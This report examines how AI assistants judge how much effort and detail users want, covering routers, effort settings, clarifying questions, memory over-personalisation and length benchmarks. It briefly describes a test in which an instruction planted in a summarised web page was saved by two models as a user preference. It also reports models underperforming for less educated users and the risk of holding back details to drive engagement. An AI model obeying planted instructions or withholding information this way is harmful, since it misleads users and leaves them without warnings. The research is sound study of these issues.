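Users of the main chat products can also set the effort themselves. Anthropic's Claude app has an effort menu. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes a slider from Instant through Medium and High to Extra High and Pro, with the upper levels limited to more expensive plans. People on the Free and Go plans have a "Think" button instead.

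Google's Gemini models have had similar controls for developers. Gemini 2.5 let developers set a budget for reasoning tokens, including a budget of zero, and Gemini 3 Pro had a "thinking level". FutureSearch, which tested models on research tasks, described that level as mainly an upper limit on reasoning. Such a limit is evidence about a user only if somebody changes it for that user.

### The GPT-5 router

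In August 2025, OpenAI tried to spare ChatGPT users from choosing between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. GPT-5 in ChatGPT included both, along with a *router*, a program that selected which one should answer each message. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the selection was based on the type of conversation, the complexity of the request, the need for tools, and explicit intent, such as "think hard about this".

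OpenAI continued to train the router on how often people preferred each response, on measured correctness, and on when users switched models. Correctness can only show how much effort a problem needs. Switching is better evidence of what people want, since someone who leaves the reasoning model for the fast one has probably decided the wait isn't worth it. A router could learn from many such switches that people planning a dinner want quick answers even when the planning is complicated. Preferences are harder to interpret, because people comparing two finished answers may not consider the wait.

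The router could therefore have learned something about how much effort users want, but mostly about what people in general want in a given kind of conversation. The system card does not list the user's earlier conversations among the router's inputs, so the router could have given the engineer and the student different models only if their messages differed.

Fortune (2025) reported that after the launch, developers complained of worse performance and many people blamed the router. OpenAI soon let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" modes, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, expected most people to want Auto (The Decoder, *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*).

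The router did make people use more reasoning. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, Altman said use of reasoning models rose from under 1 percent to 7 percent among free users, and from 7 to 24 percent among Plus subscribers. But in December 2025, OpenAI stopped switching models automatically for Free and Go users. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) give the reason as "to maximize choice".

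The Decoder cites a source who said the router had reduced daily users because the reasoning models could take minutes to reply. Reasoning also cost OpenAI more. OpenAI said free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience. In March 2026, it moved automatic switching for paying users into a configuration menu. iGeeksBlog's *ChatGPT gets a GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning slider as Luna expands free chats* reported in August that ChatGPT could still switch automatically from Instant to Medium. By the end of October, ChatGPT Business had a setting for automatic extra thinking, but the web version for Plus and Pro did not.

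The Decoder argues that OpenAI should have taught users that slower answers are often better. Some people may have left before they could discover this. Others may have judged correctly that a recipe or a joke wasn't worth a wait of several minutes. The number of daily users doesn't show which of these happened. OpenAI also wanted to save money, so its decision is weaker evidence of what users wanted.

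### Why people ask for less effort or more

OpenAI also reduced how long GPT-5.2 thought at two of its thinking levels in January 2026, because it had "observed users prefer faster responses", and lowered the standard level slightly again in February. Anthropic tried a similar change in Claude Code, its programming agent, and had to reverse it.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the company lowered the default effort from high to medium on March 4, 2026. High effort sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen, and in internal tests medium effort was only slightly less capable on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic restored the higher default on April 7, after users said they would rather choose lower effort themselves for simple tasks.

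Most users stayed on medium effort even after Anthropic added start-up notices and a selector to show them they could change it. Like silence about an answer's length, this is weak evidence that they were satisfied.

Programmers and chat users may differ partly because they find out about mistakes in different ways. Everyone notices a long wait immediately, but people notice a missing check only when they discover an error. Programmers often discover errors because faulty code fails to run, while someone who gets a plausible but wrong answer about history may never find out. Reactions to chat answers will therefore tend to favour too little effort, and a router trained on them could learn the same bias.

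The Claude Code episode supports this explanation only moderately. From March 26 to April 10, a separate bug deleted Claude's earlier reasoning from some sessions, which may account for some of the complaints. However, the bug began three weeks after the default changed, and Anthropic says the complaints started soon after that change.

A third change shows that length and effort can be hard to separate. On April 16, Anthropic told Claude Code to write at most 25 words between actions and 100 words in final replies, unless the task needed more detail. Two models later turned out to score 3 percent lower on one test, and Anthropic removed the instruction after four days. The models may have been using the text between actions to work out what to do next, which would explain why a limit meant to save reading time also reduced the quality of the work.

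Some newer features make it less important to guess correctly in advance. ChatGPT users can interrupt a long task to add information, or press an "Answer now" button to end the reasoning. GPT-6 can start answering while it is still thinking and add findings later. The engineer could then act on the first diagnosis while the reviewer waited for the rest, but the engineer might change the wrong line before a correction arrived.

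### When more reasoning does not help

A user who is happy to wait may still gain nothing from longer reasoning. *Overthinking* means reasoning for longer than a problem requires, which wastes time and can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Anthropic's *Migration guide* warns that the maximum effort level can lead to overthinking on simpler tasks. Kumar and Dobariya (2026) review conflicting studies in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*. In one, extra reasoning on complex tasks helped more than a larger model did, but in others, reasoning beyond the necessary depth did not improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it.

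Kumar and Dobariya tested whether the tone of a request changes how much a model writes. They took 570 multiple-choice questions, ten from each of 57 subjects, and put one of seven introductions before each question. The introductions were 18 to 25 words long and ranged in tone from flattery to threats. Four models answered every question ten times for each tone, with instructions to show their reasoning step by step.

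| Model | Tone with fewest tokens | Accuracy | Tone with most tokens | Accuracy | Difference in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Rude (223) | 89.0% | Sycophantic (291) | 88.6% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | Rude (1,199) | 86.8% | Very polite (1,379) | 86.3% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Rude (725) | 87.7% | Threatening (942) | 88.6% | 23.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Neutral (1,222) | 88.3% | Polite (2,195) | 87.7% | 44.3% |

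The longest responses were less accurate than the shortest for three of the four models, though the differences were small. But using fewer tokens reduced accuracy for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its responses to the neutral prompt averaged 800 tokens and were the most accurate, at 90.1 percent, and its shorter responses to the rude prompt were the least accurate.

Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy* (Fortune, November 2026) made the 44.3 percent figure the study's headline result. The figure applies only to Flash-Lite. Its shortest average, from the neutral prompt, was 44.3 percent below its longest, from the polite prompt, which means the polite prompt used 80 percent more tokens. A model costs more to run when it writes more tokens. It also uses more energy, as Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni's *Small Talk, Big Impact* (2026) found by measuring open models' replies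 to polite messages.

Kumar told Fortune that rude, urgent language produces shorter responses and polite language longer ones. But the introductions differed in their instructions as well as their tone. The rude one told the model to answer immediately and not "give any extra text", the polite one asked it to evaluate the question carefully, and the neutral one asked for a single letter. The experiment used only one introduction for each tone, so it can't separate the effect of rudeness from that of a request to be brief. Tone alone also can't explain why Flash-Lite wrote 35 percent more for the rude prompt than for the neutral one.

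An assistant trying to infer how much effort a user wants can probably learn more from the requests in these introductions than from their tone. "Do not waste my time" is good evidence that someone wants a quick answer. Flattery is almost no evidence of how much reasoning they want, yet flattering introductions got the longest responses from GPT-4o.

A hurried answer can also miss something important. Flash-Lite got 25 questions right with the neutral prompt but wrong with the rude one. About 20 of these errors happened because it took a shortcut or misremembered something. In a physics problem about a projectile launched from a truck, it ignored the truck's speed with the rude prompt and gave a wrong answer in 435 tokens. With the neutral prompt, it worked through the full calculation in 10,358 tokens and got the right answer.

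The rude prompt lowered accuracy by three percentage points, a net loss of 17 questions, so it must also have led to right answers on about eight questions that the neutral prompt got wrong. The neutral prompt produced shorter responses on average but a far longer one to the physics problem. This would fit good adjustment to difficulty, but a few selected examples can't show how often it happened.

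### How much should an agent do?

An agent, meaning an assistant that can act on files or the web, has to choose how long to reason and also the *scope* of its work: how many files to read and change, how much to check, and when to stop. The engineer wants the agent to change one line and rerun one test, while the reviewer wants it to read much of the code and change nothing.

A single effort setting can't control the amount of work and the length of the reply separately. When Anthropic introduced the setting for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it explained that lower effort tends to produce fewer actions and terse confirmations, while higher effort may produce more actions, an explanation of the plan, detailed summaries and fuller code comments. Raising the setting to get more checking can therefore also give the user more to read. An engineer who wants a carefully tested fix and a two-sentence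 reply has to ask for the short reply separately.

Lower effort can also remove work that the developer considers essential. FutureSearch found that Claude Opus 4.6 at low effort made fewer searches, compared its findings less thoroughly, and effectively ignored instructions about how to do the research. Medium effort solved the problem. A developer who lowered the setting only to shorten the reasoning could also lose some of these searches and comparisons.

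At higher effort levels in a coding product, Anthropic saw Claude Fable 5.2 sometimes start *subagents*, additional agents that work on part of a task, to review its own work. It did not see the previous version do this on the same tasks. Subagents can make up a large part of a session's cost, so a user who keeps the same effort setting after upgrading may pay for reviews they did not choose.

Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* recommends "xhigh" effort for most coding by agents, including reviews of large codebases, and lower levels for tightly scoped, urgent or cost-sensitive work. By this advice, the reviewer's task calls for "xhigh" and the engineer's for a lower level, but somebody has to identify the kind of task and change the setting.

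The scope of a task also depends on what the user has permitted. In September 2025, OpenAI added a rule to its Model Spec that an agent may act only with the user's explicit or implicit agreement on actions, subgoals and costs. It compared the agent to a consultant working under an agreed scope of work. The agent has to infer implicit agreement. "Fix this test" allows it to edit the faulty line, but probably not to rewrite every function that reads the clock. The agent can mention the other functions, as Anthropic's constitution suggests for additional bugs, without changing them.

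Reading another file takes time and tokens. Changing another file also gives the user more to review and may break something that worked. So when an agent is unsure how much the user wants, it should be more willing to read extra files than to change them. OpenAI similarly instructs agents to prefer reversible actions and to cause as little disruption as possible.

The earlier calculation can also help an agent decide when to stop checking. Suppose the reviewer's agent has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, each check costs $5 in tokens and waiting, and each one halves the remaining chance of error. With $1,000 at stake, the first four checks save $50, $25, $12.50 and $6.25 on average. A fifth would save about $3, so the agent should stop after four. For the student, who would lose only $5 from a wrong answer, the first check would save 25 cents, which is less than it costs.

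The agent can estimate the chance of error from the code and the results of its earlier checks. But the code doesn't show whether a mistake would cost $5 or $1,000, so the agent has to infer that from what it knows about the person and how they will use the answer.

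## When should a system act on its guess, ask, or ignore a remembered preference?

An assistant can use similar arithmetic to choose the length of its answer. Let p be the probability that the user wants a short answer. Suppose a long answer costs someone who wanted a short one 2 units of time and annoyance, and a short answer costs someone who needed a long one 3 units. A question costs 1 unit, because the user has to read it, reply and wait. An answer of the right length costs nothing. Unlike the cost term in the Hawkins model, which grows with everything the respondent mentions, these costs depend on what the user wanted. The average costs are

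short answer = 3(1 − p)

long answer = 2p

question = 1

| p | Short answer | Long answer | Question | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1 | Short answer |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 | Question |
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 1 | Long answer |

The short answer is best when p is above two thirds, and the long one when p is below one half. Asking is best only between those values, and it saves at most 0.2 units, at p = 0.6. An assistant that is fairly sure should therefore act on its guess. But if both mistakes were ten times as bad, asking would be best whenever p is between 0.05 and about 0.97.

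### When clarifying questions help

People also ask more often when they are unsure and a full answer would take a lot of work. In *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026), 125 people chose replies to questions such as a customer's "What drinks do you have?" They often asked what the customer wanted when there were eight drinks and no clue to the customer's taste, but tended to list all the drinks when there were only four.

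In a second experiment, 118 people rated how likely they would be to ask before following an instruction such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" Having two possible cabinets instead of one raised the rating by about 20 points out of 100, but a third cabinet added nothing. More serious potential mistakes, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer instead of opening the wrong cabinet, added only about 4 points. People may therefore respond to the stakes less than they should according to the calculation, though ratings of imagined situations are a rough guide to behaviour.

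The researchers model the choice in the first experiment with *expected regret*, the average loss from taking the best available action now instead of waiting for full information. In the example above, expected regret is the lower of the two answers' average losses, which is 1.2 at p = 0.6. Asking is worthwhile when expected regret exceeds the loss from asking.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar calculation into an assistant. The assistant lists several guesses about what the user wants, gives each a weight, and simulates the user's reply to a possible question. It asks only if it expects the reply to improve the result enough to outweigh the burden of the exchange. On simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the preferences.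 A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions.

The assistant asked fewer questions when simulated users could correct its answer afterwards, because a correction often supplied the same information. This matters for length because corrections such as "shorter" and "why?" are easy to type. Suppose the penalty for giving too little falls from 3 to 1 because the user can ask for more. The short answer then has an average penalty of 1 − p, and asking first is never worthwhile. The short answer is best when p is above one third, and the long one is best when p is below it.

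Real users may not answer many questions. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026), 76 people tried to get an image generator to reproduce a photograph. An assistant could ask up to 15 questions in each round, but people answered a median of three. The researchers trained one version of the assistant by hiding details from full image descriptions and rewarding it for recovering them from a simulated user. With this version, people answered 2.8 questions on average instead of 4.9, finished about a minute and a half sooner and got closer matches. But its questions were longer, and the exchange averaged 267 words instead of 195, so the number of questions alone understates the work involved.

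Willingness to answer also depends on the setting. Paid workers in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020) answered an average of 11.4 questions per product, while only one in ten people in the health study described earlier directly answered the assistant's questions. According to *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022), search-engine users can skip a question and click on a result, but they engage more with specific questions. The number of suggested replies had little effect in *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020), where engagement stayed within about 5 percent of the average.

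Even a few ignored questions can cancel the benefit of asking. If one user in ten leaves without replying, and leaving without an answer carries a penalty of 3, the average penalty for asking rises from 1 to 1.2. At p = 0.6, that is no better than guessing. An assistant that asks should probably offer a concrete choice, such as "Do you want just the fix, or also why it failed?"

Questions can also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people advice on everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Two of the three answers each person saw broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing delivery in two weeks when the lock had to be installed within one.

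| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| All answers accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable because the answers followed the preferences people had just given, but that doesn't justify accepting more faulty answers. People were also more likely to accept an error in a part of the decision they had been asked about (60 percent) than one elsewhere (43 percent). They may have assumed, for example, that an assistant that asked about installation had got that part right. People who answered questions were more satisfied, so a developer who measured only satisfaction would miss that they also accepted more faulty answers.

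### When the user cannot repair the mistake

A user can ask for more detail only if they know something is missing. The student who gets a two-sentence diagnosis can tell that they don't understand it, but someone who gets an answer without an important warning may have no reason to ask for more.

In an example from *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026), a user with an attached garage asks where to put a generator to keep it out of the rain. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which had a stored note that the user wanted very short answers and no warnings, replied "Under an eave or awning." The reply left out the danger of carbon monoxide entering the house.

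A user who wants a short answer needs this warning just as much, so p should not affect whether the assistant includes it. Suppose reading the warning loses the user 0.05 units, and leaving it out creates a one-in-1,000 chance of losing 10,000. Leaving it out then loses 10 units on average, 200 times as much as reading it. The same reasoning justifies omitting trivial caveats. A one-in-a-million chance of losing 100 units is an average loss of 0.0001, far less than the loss from reading the caveat.

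Cahyono tested five models on 100 everyday decisions, each with two or three points that could change the decision or protect the user. Adding "Prefers short, simple answers" to memory made every model leave out more of these points. The share of answers missing at least one point rose from 16 to 64 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 4 to 12 percent for GPT-6 Luna. Between 78 and 96 percent of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. Short answers can still include such points, as the same Gemini model once did when it fit a warning to keep a generator at a distance in 23 words.

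Telling the models never to leave out critical information, and to disclose any details they omitted, had a limited effect. In a test where memory described an anxious user who liked brevity and the user also asked for simplicity, this instruction cut the share of answers with undisclosed omissions to between 2 and 8 percent. But 58 percent of Gemini's answers still lacked a critical point, down from 68 percent, so the instruction mostly led Gemini to disclose omissions rather than avoid them.

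A two-stage method restored more of the missing content in four of the five models. The model first listed one to three points the user had to know, without seeing the user's profile, and then adapted the answer to that profile. This separates what the user needs to know from how they like to read it. The method requires extra computation, and the model can still miss a danger in the first stage.

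### Putting the answer first

If the assistant gives the short answer first and the detail after it, a wrong guess costs less. Someone who wants a short answer can stop after the first lines, so the rest might cost them 0.3 units instead of 2. Someone who wants more can keep reading. The average cost is

answer first, then detail = 0.3p

This is always below 1, so it beats asking, and it beats an ordinary long answer at every value of p above zero. The short answer alone is better only if

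3(1 − p) < 0.3p

which requires p to be above about 0.91. If the user can easily ask for more, at a cost of 1, the threshold falls to about 0.77. During an outage, the assistant may be sure enough to send the engineer two sentences and nothing else. When it can't tell whether the sender is the engineer or the reviewer, it can give the diagnosis first and the evidence below.

Layering an answer only works if people can easily skip the detail. A reader can stop at a heading, but someone listening to a voice assistant has to interrupt it or wait. Readers who stop early will miss a warning at the end, so the first lines have to include anything that could change what the user does, such as the garage warning.

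Some requests have no useful first answer. If the right dose of medicine depends on a child's weight, the assistant has to ask for the weight. An email or a wedding speech can't start with a short version, because the user wants a finished text of one length. Giving a student the fix first may spoil an exercise in finding it.

A one-line answer can also make a personal choice for the user. Twenty of Cahyono's scenarios, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance, depended on the user's priorities. With neutral memory, the models picked an option without explaining the trade-off at most 3 percent of the time. With a stored preference for short answers, Gemini did so 38 percent of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 33 percent. For these questions, the first line of the answer should say what the choice depends on.

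### When a remembered preference does not apply

A remembered preference is evidence about p, but it may not fit the current situation. Suppose the engineer wants short answers in 80 percent of conversations during outages and 30 percent of those on quiet afternoons. After an outage, the assistant stores "prefers short answers". If it follows this note and answers briefly on a quiet afternoon, the engineer's average loss is 2.1 units, compared with 0.6 for a long answer. Researchers call this mistake *over-personalisation*, which means applying a stored preference where the context rules it out.

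*Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026) investigated why models do this. Its 690 test cases contained 3,557 preferences, 72 percent of which the model should have set aside. The researchers tested models in four conditions. In the first, models only labelled each preference "apply" or "suppress". In the second, they answered without labelling. In the third, they labelled the preferences and then answered in the same response. In the fourth, they labelled the preferences in a separate call, and the researchers inserted those labels into the request for an answer.

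This table shows the results on BenchPreS, a set of tasks where a user's preferred style may not suit the recipient. GPT-5.4 scored each answer from 1 to 10 on how strongly it reflected the preferences it should have suppressed.

| Model | Correctly suppressed when only labelling | Leakage: answer directly | Leakage: label and answer together | Leakage: label in a separate call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
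| Ministral-3-8B | 84% | 9.33 | 8.62 | 2.71 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 79% | 9.04 | 6.87 | 3.32 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91% | 9.51 | 3.12 | 1.84 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99% | 9.44 | 1.83 | 1.06 |

Gemma could identify nearly every preference that didn't apply, but still used them heavily when it answered directly. Labelling the preferences separately nearly eliminated this misuse and hardly changed how well Gemma followed the preferences that did apply. The other three models followed applicable preferences better with the labelling.

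The separate call helped less when the model had to infer preferences from earlier conversation, as it often would have to for length. In those cases, Gemma's leakage fell from 6.77 to 4.93. For the two Ministral models, labelling and answering together worked better than doing them separately. A separate decision therefore can't make up for weak evidence about what the person prefers.

To find the cause, Jang and colleagues measured the model's leaning towards each label:

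decision score = log P(apply) − log P(suppress)

A score above zero means the model favours applying the preference. Telling the model that it would have to write an answer afterwards raised the score for every model and dataset. Telling it to write "Task completed." afterwards did not produce the same increase. For example, if there are only two labels, a score of −1 gives "apply" a 27 percent chance. Raising the score by 2 would increase that chance to 73 percent and reverse the decision.

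The models could still tell suitable preferences from unsuitable ones about as well as before, but now leaned towards applying all of them. Subtracting a fixed amount from the score raised the share of unsuitable preferences that the 8-billion-parameter Ministral model correctly suppressed on BenchPreS from 15 to 71 percent, but the model also followed fewer of the suitable ones. Raising the reasoning effort of another model, GPT-OSS-20B, from low to high barely changed its leakage.

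*OP-Bench* (2026) offers a partly different explanation, since the models it tested gave more attention to each token of retrieved memory than to each token of the user's question. Larger models make the mistake too. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight leading models on pairs of situations in which a preference suited only one. The models used the preference in both situations in 71 to 92 percent of the scored pairs.

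An assistant should therefore decide whether a memory applies before it starts writing, and give the current conversation priority. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), user profiles became less valuable as the conversation revealed more about what people wanted. A stored note should also record the circumstances behind the preference. For example, the note "Wanted two sentences during an outage" would give the assistant a reason to write more when there is no outage.

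### Unequal treatment

Models carry information about users' education and other attributes, which they could use to give some people less thorough answers. Suppose an assistant assumes that 70 percent of less fluent writers want short answers, when only half do. It gives them all short answers, with an average loss of 1.5 units instead of the 1 unit that long answers would have produced, and the whole loss falls on the group it misjudged.

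In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara put short biographies before multiple-choice questions. GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 were all less accurate on questions about common misconceptions when the biography described someone with less education or weaker English. Claude refused to answer almost 11 percent of the time when the biography described a less educated non-native speaker, compared with 3.6 percent when there was no biography.

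Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested 34 open models with requests whose fluency was rated in several aspects, each on a four-level scale. Answers scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher out of five for each one-level improvement in an aspect of fluency, and 0.21 points higher when the model was ten times as large. A language model wrote the less fluent versions, and some may have lost part of the original meaning, so the lower scores don't necessarily reflect a judgement about the writer. *Facts Do Care About Your Language* (2025) found that one Llama model tended to give shorter answers in languages with fewer speakers, but this may reflect a lack of training data.

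Experts can also get less complete answers. Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, asked six models how to quit smoking and varied how the user introduced themselves. Five of the six gave self-described experts fewer basic facts than novices. Claude Sonnet covered 2.7 of seven types of fact for experts and 4.2 for novices. The models may have left out basic facts because a pulmonologist would already know them, which is reasonable unless the pulmonologist wanted a checklist.

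All six models also named prescription medicines less often to 16-year-old personas than to adult ones, by 32 to 67 percentage points. Some difference is appropriate because US regulators have not approved these medicines for adolescents, so giving every user the same content is not always the right goal. Age may not explain the whole gap, because the personas also differed in smoking history and occupation.

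One reply to this objection is to set a minimum set of facts. Yousefi and colleagues told the models to give everyone the same core facts when relevant and to vary only the tone, wording and level of detail. This "factual floor" narrowed the gap between teenagers and adults by 25 to 62 points. But it increased the total number of facts that some models gave and reduced it for others, so a developer has to test it on each model. Someone also has to decide which facts to include, which is easier for smoking, where official guidance exists, than for a failing test.

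### Control, privacy and the developer's interests

Users can lose control of an assistant's inferences if they don't know it has made them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved and found no explicit request to remember 96 percent of them. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found that 95 percent of 7,051 memory updates were automatic. OpenAI tells users in its documentation that ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked, but also that they are in control.

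Explicit length controls, such as a slider or an instruction like "one sentence", answer part of this objection because they let the user overrule the assistant's guess. But most Claude Code users kept the default effort setting even after Anthropic drew attention to it, so many people would probably still depend on the guess. A length control also doesn't show the user which facts a shorter answer will leave out. In Cahyono's tests, an explicit request to keep things simple made GPT-6 Luna choose for the user in 30 percent of the questions about personal priorities.

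Developers can also let users see and edit what the assistant remembers. People interviewed for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) asked for this, as well as for memories that expire and warnings when memories conflict. Editing would also help with false entries. Cahyono also had the models summarise a web page in which someone had planted an instruction for AI systems. Two of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, always saved it as the user's preference for very short answers with no warnings. Gemini's median answer then fell from 482 words to 4. A user who checked the memory page could delete the entry, but someone who had just asked for a summary would have little reason to look.

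Letting users see a remembered preference helps less when the preference is accurate. A user who does prefer short answers would read "Prefers short, simple answers", agree with it and leave it in place, without knowing that it had led the system to omit a warning about the generator. A system with editable memory therefore also needs a rule that keeps critical information in the answer, whatever length the user prefers.

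Privacy is a problem even when the preference is harmless. To learn that someone wants short answers, an assistant may record that they are anxious, inexperienced or in trouble at work. When a user mentioned anxiety and difficulty with forms in an unrelated chat, all five models Cahyono tested usually saved that information. Storing only the preferred style and discarding the reason reveals less, but it may make answers worse. In the same tests, a note about preferring short answers increased omissions by 7 to 47 percentage points, while a description of an anxious user increased them by 3 to 12. Using only the current conversation avoids both kinds of note, but the user may have to repeat their preferences.

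Finally, the developer pays for long answers and may profit from longer conversations. If the developer adds 0.5 units to the cost of a long answer to cover its own expenses, the assistant will give one only when p is below 0.25, instead of below 0.5. When p is between 0.25 and 0.5, it will ask a question even though the long answer would be better for the user. A developer paid for engagement could count each extra exchange as a benefit and have the assistant hold back details to prompt another message.

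A user can't tell from a short answer or a polite question whether the assistant is serving them or the company. A length control limits this problem only for users who change it. Developers could also publish which costs the assistant counts and exclude their own expenses. Outsiders would still need to check the answers, because a reward model trained on satisfaction or engagement can favour the company's interests even without an explicit term for them.

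## How could this kind of inference be tested?

A test needs a right answer to compare the inference with, but nobody can observe how much a person wanted to read. If a student replies "thanks" to a 300-word explanation, 200 or 450 words might have suited them just as well. A tester also can't repeat the same occasion with an answer of a different length and compare the person's reactions.

Several lengths are usually acceptable, so a test that marks 300 words as right and 250 as wrong would mostly measure noise. Human and model graders' judgments aren't enough on their own, because both are prone to length bias. A good test also has to show that a high score doesn't just come from a sensible default, since giving everyone 150 words will suit many people.

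### Tests that a fixed length could pass

A test can avoid this problem by using only requests for which almost everyone wants a short answer. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, collected 304 such requests in a benchmark called YapBench. Of these, 126 ask for a single fact, such as the freezing point of water, and 118 ask for one line of code. The other 60 are too vague to answer, such as "help" or a row of smileys, so the ideal reply is a brief question or acknowledgement.

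The researchers wrote the shortest adequate answer to each prompt and measured how many extra characters a model used:

excess = max(0, length of reply − length of shortest adequate answer)

A model's overall score is the average of its median excess in the three groups. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, had the best score of the 76 models, 23 excess characters, while GPT-5.2 came ninth with 87. When the researchers asked for the largest planet, GPT-3.5 Turbo replied with one word, and three newer models added facts such as Jupiter's diameter.

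Models' results differ widely between tasks, which the overall score does not show. GPT-5.2 typically used 190 extra characters on vague messages but 21 on one-line code. Grok 4 Fast used 154 on factual questions and fewer than two on code.

YapBench counts characters, which keeps graders' preference for length out of the results. But its formula doesn't penalise answers that are too short, and Borisov and colleagues didn't check whether answers were correct, because they considered the factual and coding prompts trivial for nearly any model. An assistant that replied to everything with a full stop would get a perfect score. A correctness check would fix that, but an assistant that always answered in one line would still score very well, because no prompt needs more. The researchers plan to add tasks that need detailed answers. For now, YapBench can show that a model's default is too long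 for simple requests, but not whether the model adjusts to the person asking.

Another approach is to simulate users with different tastes. In *LikeBench* (Rahman, Sun and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet played 50 users, each with a detailed personality and a preferred response length. Each user talked to five models over ten sessions of five turns and rated every reply from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, including whether its length was comfortable and whether its depth suited the user's knowledge.

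Rating depth and length separately revealed a difference that a single rating for the whole reply would have hidden. GPT-5 scored highest of the five models for depth, with 4.40, but came fourth for length, with 3.49. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 3.93 for depth and 3.95 for length. When the researchers read GPT-5's replies, they found that it often gave long, comprehensive answers to users who preferred brevity.

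An assistant that gives everyone a medium-length answer could still do well on LikeBench, because that length might satisfy most of the 50 users fairly well. Rahman and colleagues compared the models with one another, not with such an assistant. Improvement over the ten sessions would be better evidence of inference, since an assistant with a fixed answer length can't learn what each user wants. Average ratings rose over the first three sessions, then fell as the conversations became more complicated, leaving a flat or slightly downward trend over all ten. The models may still have learned something, because the harder sessions could have cancelled the benefit. The trend also combines all seven qualities, so it can't show whether the models got better at judging length.

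### Tests in which context changes the preference

A stronger test gives the same person different preferences in different situations. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains 756 histories of this kind. In one, a researcher wants classical methods emphasised when writing with one colleague and computational methods when writing with another. The model receives a new request along with eight earlier conversations in which the user reveals such preferences through feedback. It has to state which preference applies and, in a separate task, write a response that satisfies it.

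None of the ten models, all from early 2025 or before, reached 50 percent precision (the share of the preferences it stated that were right) or 65 percent recall (the share of the true preferences that it found). Current models would probably do better. The tested models' combined scores rose by roughly 20 to 30 points when they saw only the relevant conversations. The researchers examined 50 of DeepSeek-R1's worst answers, and 86 percent used a preference from the wrong context, which is a form of over-personalisation.

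A model that uses a fixed default is unlikely to state these preferences correctly, because they are too specific to guess. For example, one user wants procedures broken into tiny numbered steps with a check after each section. The written responses are easier to game, because the judge scores how well a response satisfies the hidden preference, and a long response could do well by covering many possible wishes.

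A model could also earn some credit on CUPID by always copying the user's most recent preference, without matching it to the context. Kim and colleagues expected users who had changed their minds to be the hardest cases, but most models did best on them. The current preference tended to appear near the end of these histories, and models seemed to rely on the latest conversations. Most of the preferences in CUPID also concern content, so it provides little direct evidence about length.

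Li and colleagues come closer to testing this inference. Their simulated users can prefer terse replies at work and detailed ones in private, and the assistant has to choose between the two before it replies. To make the users coherent, the researchers took the preferences from television characters. They changed the characters' names because models could guess 53 percent of the preferences with the original names, compared with 46 percent from the anonymous profile and 45 percent by random guessing.

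Models with no memory of the user chose correctly 49.6 percent of the time across all the preferences tested, so a default can get about half the choices right. A file of notes about earlier sessions raised this to 59.2 percent. A second measure used pairs of preferences that differed between work and private life, and gave credit only when the model was right in both. By that measure, models scored 14.4 percent with the notes and 21.8 percent without them. The difference could be chance, but the notes clearly didn't help models tell the two contexts apart. Models with notes carried a preference from one context into the other in 27 percent of these pairs, compared with 6 percent for models without them.

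When answers are scored in pairs, a model that always uses the same setting gets no credit, because one setting can't be right in both contexts. A model can still get some pairs right by luck. If it guessed independently each time, it would get both answers right in 25 percent of pairs with two settings to choose from, and in 11 percent with three. The four memory systems averaged between 14 and 22 percent, so they showed little sign of inferring anything about context.

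The same test measures the length a model chooses separately from the length it writes. Without memory, GPT-5.6 Sol chose "detailed" on all 24 occasions. When told outright that the user wanted terse replies, models nearly always chose "terse", but only half of their replies were terse enough to pass. In another condition, a model chose "terse", planned "one compact block", and then wrote six numbered steps, and the simulated user complained about the length.

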